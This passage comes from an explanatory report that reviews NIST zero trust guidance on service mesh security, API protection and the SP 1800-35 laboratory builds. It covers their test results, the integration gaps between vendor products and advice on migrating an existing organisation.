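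A cloud-native application consists of many small programs called microservices, which may run in several clouds and in the organisation's own data centres. One user click can set off a series of calls between microservices. The supplement assumes that the organisation runs a service mesh, a layer of software that connects the services and handles their security, so that developers do not have to write those functions into each one. Butcher works for Tetrate, which sells service mesh software, so he has a commercial interest in this design.

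#### Service identities and proxies

Microservices often move between machines, which changes their network addresses. Load balancers and other equipment can also hide the address a call came from. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore want each service to have its own identity, such as a SPIFFE ID, a string that names one particular service. The service presents this ID in a document that others can verify cryptographically, usually a digital certificate. The credential should be short-lived to limit how long a thief could use it.

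Proxies act as the enforcement points. A *sidecar* proxy sits beside each service and intercepts all traffic to and from it. An *ingress* proxy handles requests entering a cluster, a group of services managed together, and an *egress* proxy handles those leaving it. Nothing should be able to bypass the proxies. They must also be independent of the application's code, so a bug in the payroll service should not disable the check in front of it.

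Each cluster has its own control plane, which distributes rules to its proxies. The clusters could share one control plane, but a single failure could then affect all of them. A global control plane keeps the rules consistent and can shut down the control plane of a compromised cluster.

The system makes five checks:

1. It encrypts the connection between the two services.
2. It authenticates the calling service.
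3. It checks that this service may make this call.
4. It authenticates the user behind the call.
5. It checks that this user may do this to this resource.

Checking both the service and the user guards against two attacks. A hijacked notification service cannot order a payment by relying on the permissions of the user whose request it is handling, and a clerk without permission to order payments cannot do so through a trusted service.

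The tension in SP 800-207 between per-request and per-session checks also arises when services connect to each other. Chandramouli and Butcher would prefer services to authenticate each other on every request, but think this would disrupt response times too much. Instead, services authenticate when they open a connection and then reuse it. The connection usually lasts no longer than the service's certificate, and can be limited to 15 to 30 minutes. SP 800-207 sets no such limit, so even a rough number is an improvement. The user's permission is still included in every request.

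#### Why network rules remain

SP 800-207A combines two tiers of policy. Network-tier policy controls which parts of the network can communicate, mostly through firewall rules. Identity-tier policy controls what each user and service can do.

In the supplement's example, Service 1 runs in a cloud and needs data from Service 2 in the organisation's data centre. A firewall rule lets the cloud's egress proxy reach the data centre's ingress proxy on one port. An identity rule then lets Service 1 read from Service 2, but only from the path "/public".

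The firewall alone cannot distinguish between services in the same cloud cluster or between the paths they request. If an attacker takes over a third service in the cluster, its traffic leaves through the same egress proxy, so the firewall allows it, but the sidecar beside Service 2 rejects the call because it comes from the wrong service. If the attacker takes over Service 1 instead, the call succeeds but can only read what is under "/public".

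Network rules alone would also need constant editing as services move. An identity rule such as "the order service may call the inventory service" stays the same wherever the two services run, and a person can check it for mistakes much more easily than a list of address ranges and port numbers.

Chandramouli and Butcher give several reasons for keeping the network tier anyway. Some regulations and industry standards, including the one for payment card data, still require it. Location helps in judging how risky a request is. Service names can differ between clouds and data centres, which makes identity rules hard to apply consistently, although a common naming scheme helps.

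They conclude that the combination is more secure than either tier alone, even if the organisation relaxes some of its firewall rules. The argument is convincing, but they report no tests of it. Looser firewall rules also make the organisation more dependent on whatever issues the identities. An attacker who could issue false certificates could impersonate any service, and the firewalls would block less than before.

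Organisations often do not know which calls between services are legitimate. The supplement proposes recording the calls that services make today and writing the rules from that record. The record may include an intruder's activity, which is also a risk in SP 800-207's tuning phase.

#### Later guidance on proxies and APIs

SP 800-207A covers only meshes with sidecars, because designs without them were still at an early stage in 2023. SP 800-233 (NIST, 2024) scores the threats to different proxy arrangements and recommends which to use for low-, medium- and high-risk applications.

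SP 800-228, *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), adds controls for designing and running application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs request data and actions from each other. The controls apply to internal callers as well as external ones. NIST published the guidelines in June 2025 and added tables of risks and controls in March 2026. A draft companion on a common type of API, *Guidelines for the Secure Deployment of RESTful Web APIs* (NIST, 2026), followed in May.

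SP 800-228 also describes the trade-offs of moving enforcement closer to the resource. A single central gateway is easy to audit and requires little work from the teams that write the applications. But if it fails, every API behind it becomes unavailable, and an attacker already inside the network may be able to bypass it. Placing a gateway beside each service largely avoids both problems, but the system has to make many more policy checks, auditors have to verify enforcement in many places, and each application team has more to run. A hybrid keeps common tasks such as authentication at the centre and moves decisions about permissions to the applications. Chandramouli and Butcher consider all three capable of meeting their controls, and note that many organisations use a combination.

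## What NIST learned from building 19 examples

In 2020 Rose and colleagues wrote in an appendix to SP 800-207 that the available products were too immature for widespread adoption. No single product supplied every component, and few could handle every kind of work in an organisation. There were also no agreed measures of success, so an organisation that had spent heavily on zero trust would have had trouble showing that it was safer.

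Products relied on proprietary interfaces to exchange information, which creates a risk of vendor lock-in. If a policy engine stores its rules in one supplier's format, the organisation may have to translate every rule before it can switch suppliers. It may have to do so quickly if the supplier suffers a breach or goes out of business. Rose and colleagues advised buyers to weigh the cost of switching before choosing a product.

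The NCCoE set out to see what organisations could build with commercial products. In October 2020 it invited vendors to take part, in July 2022 it released a first draft describing two examples, and in June 2025 it published the final guide, SP 1800-35. By then Borchert and colleagues had worked with 24 vendors to assemble 19 example architectures, which they call builds.

### The laboratory and the builds

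The laboratory simulated four organisations, each behind its own firewall and equipped like a typical organisation that has not yet adopted zero trust. One had a branch office. All four could test remote access from a simulated coffee shop, and the laboratory was connected to several commercial clouds. Each build's name gives its organisation and number, so E1B2 is Build 2 in Enterprise 1.

The team added capabilities in three phases, because it expected most organisations to start with the equipment they already have.

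| Phase | Number of builds | What the builds could use |
|---|---|---|
| EIG crawl | 3 | Identity products as policy engines, protecting resources on the organisation's own premises |
| EIG run | 3 | Other policy engines, cloud resources, tools that discover devices, and secure tunnels to resources |
| SDP, microsegmentation and SASE | 13 | Any part of NIST's reference architecture |

Secure access service edge (SASE), an approach not included in SP 800-207, combines networking and security functions in one service that a provider runs mainly in the cloud. The networking side manages the links between an organisation's sites. The security side includes a web filter, a firewall, a broker that controls the use of cloud applications, and a service that connects users to individual applications instead of the whole network.

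With SASE, an employee in a coffee shop connects to the provider, which checks the employee and the laptop and then opens a path to the personnel database. The provider typically runs the policy decision point and many of the enforcement points. This leaves fewer gateways for the organisation to maintain, but an outage or breach at the provider could affect all the organisation's sites at once. Five builds used SASE, and four of those combined it with SDP or microsegmentation.

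### The tests

Borchert and colleagues defined eight use cases, each with one or more scenarios.

| Use case | Example of a scenario |
|---|---|
| A. Discovery | The system finds a new device and authenticates it |
| B. The organisation's own accounts | Someone uses a stolen credential from a personal device |
| C. Accounts from a trusted partner organisation | A partner's employee gets limited access because of the state of the device |
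| D. Other outside accounts that the organisation has registered | The account gets temporary privileges for one task |
| E. Guests without an account | A visitor can reach only the public internet |
| F. Confidence level | A session ends because the device no longer complies with policy |
| G. Calls between services | A program on the premises requests data from the cloud |
| H. Data-level security | Opening sensitive data triggers a request for a second proof of identity |

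Testers ran a scenario by hand if it needed a person, for example to answer a multifactor prompt. They could automate the others with Mandiant Security Validation, software that imitates attackers to see whether defences respond. The team put virtual machines called actors on every subnetwork and controlled them over a separate management network, so they did not have to open extra holes in the firewalls they were testing. They also had an isolated environment where they could infect a copy of a system with malware.

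The early builds went through only some of these tests. The crawl phase left out cloud resources, stolen credentials, temporary privileges, extra authentication during a session, partner accounts, confidence levels and calls between services. Its results therefore don't show how the builds would handle an attacker with a stolen password, one of the most obvious threats to any access system. In the run phase, builds E1B2 and E3B2 added cloud resources and stolen credentials but none of the others. All eight use cases were in scope for the 13 later builds.

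### What the crawl builds could check

Build E1B1 used products from Okta and Ivanti as its policy engines. According to NIST's *EIG Crawl Phase Demonstration Results*, it admitted authenticated users with compliant phones and blocked noncompliant phones. But NIST labelled many of its results "partial success" because the build could not check the condition of the machine that hosted the resource. E3B1, which used Microsoft's policy engine, could not check this either.

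This omission is serious by NIST's own standard. Borchert and colleagues call authenticating the hosting machine fundamental to an access decision, and checking its health highly desirable. Without these steps, an employee might pass every check and then enter confidential information on a server that an attacker controls.

The crawl builds also had no way to keep an unauthenticated device off the network. This is the main weakness of enhanced identity governance on an open network, and it prevented the team from completing the tests for authenticating devices as they joined. The builds could not reduce a noncompliant device's access either, for instance by letting it read records but not change them, and E1B1 and E2B1 could only block it.

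One set of tests covered what happens when a session expires. In build E2B1, a user with a compliant device opened GitLab, a service for storing software code, in a session that NIST had set to time out after one minute for the demonstration. After the timeout, the testers turned off the device's firewall, which broke the access policy, and the build denied the user access. The test does not show whether the build would have detected this change during an open session. If it would not, and an organisation set the timeout to eight hours, a device that became unsafe in the morning might keep its access until the evening.

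The detailed results also narrow some of the claims in the main guide. Borchert and colleagues write that E1B1 verifies the health of requesting devices, but NIST tested this only with mobile devices, because the build could not automatically use a desktop computer's health in its decisions. E2B1 and E3B1 could also check Windows and macOS computers.

NIST assumed some results. Enterprise 2 had no branch office, but NIST gave E2B1 the same results for the branch office as for the main office because it reasoned that the same network policies would apply. E3B1 had no branch office either, but there NIST marked the branch-office tests as impossible. Because of this inconsistency, it is unwise to rank the builds by counting their successes.

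### What changed in the later builds

The run phase filled several of these gaps. The builds could discover new devices and block those that did not comply with policy. They could also open secure tunnels to individual resources, including some in the cloud, while hiding those resources from everyone else. Remote employees could reach a cloud resource without first sending their traffic through the organisation's network.

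E1B2, which used Zscaler as its policy engine, still could not calculate trust scores. It could allow or deny access based on a fixed set of device checks, but no vendor in the build had a scoring product that worked with Zscaler's. The build also lacked a compatible endpoint protection product, which would defend the device and supply more detail about its condition, so it could not automatically fix a problem on a noncompliant laptop. These gaps came from the mix of vendors in the build and don't show that Zscaler's product is incapable of these functions.

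NIST classifies the next build in Enterprise 1, E1B3, as a software-defined perimeter and E1B2 as enhanced identity governance, but NIST's *Enterprise 1 Build 3 (E1B3)* lists the same products for both. E1B3 probably lacked a trust score too, since it had no additional product to calculate one.

Enterprise 2 improved more clearly. Its crawl build, E2B1, got limited information about devices from Cisco Duo but had no full endpoint protection product. E2B3 added one, along with microsegmentation.

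### Products that do not share what they know

Build E3B2 combined Microsoft's identity and device management products with Forescout's tools for discovering and controlling devices. Forescout's product could retrieve information from Microsoft Intune about noncompliant devices, but it couldn't send its own findings to Intune. As a result, for devices without a connection to Microsoft's identity service, the service could accept a sign-in from a laptop that Forescout's product had already identified as unsafe.

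The problem grows with the number of decision points. E3B3 used five products from Microsoft and Forescout as policy engines or decision points, and E2B3 used three from Ping Identity and Cisco. Borchert and colleagues found that decision points typically do not share information. One may have data showing that a laptop is missing patches while another has data showing that its user is behaving strangely, and each might allow a request that it would refuse if it had both facts.

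Policies also end up in several places, such as the identity system, the endpoint protection product and the network equipment. An administrator who wants to know whether a contractor can open the personnel database may have to check all of them. Borchert and colleagues recommend keeping a record of every access rule and where it is configured. This is useful advice, but people have to keep the record by hand, a job that compatible products could automate.

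They would also like the systems that collect security logs to send information to the decision point in real time. Tools that protect data should report the requests they deny. For example, if a tool reported that it had stopped an employee from copying a confidential file, the decision point could use that warning when the same employee asks to open the payroll system.

The 2020 complaint about proprietary interfaces therefore still applied in 2025. Borchert and colleagues note that organisations lack a standard way to distribute and enforce policy across products, and they call for more integration between vendors. The team used only connections that the vendors already offered and wrote no custom software. An organisation with skilled programmers might do better by writing its own connections, but it would have to maintain them.

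One alternative is to buy most of the system from a single company. E3B5 used products from Microsoft, Mandiant and Tenable, while E1B4 used products from ten companies. Both also used certificates from DigiCert. Relying on one main supplier may make integration easier, but it also makes switching to another supplier harder.

### From the laboratory to real organisations

The project answers the doubt raised in 2020 about whether the products were ready at all. NIST and its partners built working examples with many policy engines and published instructions so others could copy them. Anyone planning a similar system can look up which products worked together and which did not.

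The evidence that zero trust prevents breaches is much weaker. The tests show whether a function worked in a given scenario, such as denying access to a noncompliant phone. The general findings contain no figures for the share of simulated attacks that the builds stopped, what the builds cost or how much they slowed people down. The evaluation was not independent, because the vendors supplied the products and some of their employees co-wrote the guide. Borchert and colleagues do not endorse the products and leave each organisation to assess its own risks before adopting the guidance.

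The laboratory was also easier to protect than most real networks. Borchert and colleagues started with a clean environment and installed everything in it, so they knew what they had to defend. An organisation that has bought equipment over decades and gone through mergers may not know this. The project also excluded industrial control systems, the Internet of Things (connected devices such as sensors and cameras), and the work of finding and classifying an organisation's data.

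Borchert and colleagues go too far in claiming that breaking into one resource gives an attacker no advantage in reaching others nearby. Their own migration advice lets several low-value resources share a trust zone, which allows the same lateral movement as an enclave gateway.

The Government Accountability Office's audit of federal agencies gives more useful evidence on adoption than NIST's laboratory builds. Most of the agencies had not fully addressed federal guidance, which suggests that having suitable products is not enough. Borchert and colleagues, like the officials in that audit, list a lack of resources as an obstacle. But the audit covered plans, so it cannot show whether zero trust reduced breaches or was worth its cost. That would require breach and spending records from similar organisations with and without zero trust, or from the same organisations before and after the change.

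### Moving an existing organisation to zero trust

SP 800-207 recommends a gradual migration that begins with an inventory of users, service accounts, devices and important processes. The organisation then picks one process for a pilot, preferably one whose failure would not disrupt everything else. A cloud service for remote staff may be a good choice because the old perimeter gives it little protection.

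For the initial tuning phase, SP 800-207 suggests a reporting-only mode, in which administrators compare the logs with the policies they have written. If they see in the logs that a rule would have locked out the payroll team at the end of the month, for example, they can fix it before enforcing the policies. They then extend the system to another process.

NIST's planning guide CSWP 20, *Planning for a Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, 2022), connects this work to the Risk Management Framework, a process federal agencies already use to manage security. For a payroll system, for example, an agency would prepare by identifying the people and assets involved, then categorise the system by the harm a breach could cause. It would next select, implement and assess security controls. A senior official would decide whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system, and staff would continue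 to monitor it.

Rose's guide also stresses that zero trust needs cooperation from people outside the security team, some of whom may know little about risk analysis. A payroll manager, for example, knows which staff need access on payday and what happens if they can't get it. A security engineer working alone could easily write a policy that looks strict but keeps staff from doing their work.

Borchert and colleagues draw seven recommendations from the builds:

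1. **Make an inventory.** Find all hardware, software, data and services, including those in the cloud, since the system may not protect a resource that nobody has listed.
2. **Write access policies.** Deny access by default and allow only what each task requires. An organisation replacing a full remote connection to its network can watch the traffic first, then allow only the applications that each group of users needs.
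3. **Identify existing security tools.** Keep or repurpose them where possible, and check that any new product works with them.
4. **Decide where to put enforcement points.** Isolate critical resources first, and let less valuable ones share a zone.
5. **Add components in stages.** Start with identity management and device health checks, and strongly consider multifactor authentication. Put monitoring tools in place beforehand, so that staff can see the effect of each change.
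6. **Test the result.** Try both permitted and forbidden requests from different places and devices, and repeat the tests after the rollout.
7. **Keep adapting.** Review policies and equipment as threats, technology and the organisation's work change.

Following the advice to watch existing traffic before writing policies reduces the risk of blocking legitimate work, but it can also preserve access that people don't need. If half the company has always been able to open the personnel database, the logs will show many people using it, and someone still has to decide who should lose access.

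Most organisations will run zero trust alongside perimeter security during the migration, and perhaps indefinitely. Rose and colleagues doubt that a large organisation can convert everything in one technology refresh cycle. Some old systems cannot work with modern enforcement points, and replacing them may cost more than the organisation will spend. Identity management, device management and logging therefore have to support both approaches.

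Attackers have good reason to look for the part that the organisation has not converted to zero trust. A hospital might put its patient records behind a strict enforcement point but leave old scanners and their workstations on an open internal network. An intruder who takes over one workstation could move between the others, disrupt the scanners and look for an administrator's credentials. If that administrator account also works on the records system, the intruder could try it there, and the hospital would be relying on multifactor authentication, device checks and narrow permissions to keep the records safe.
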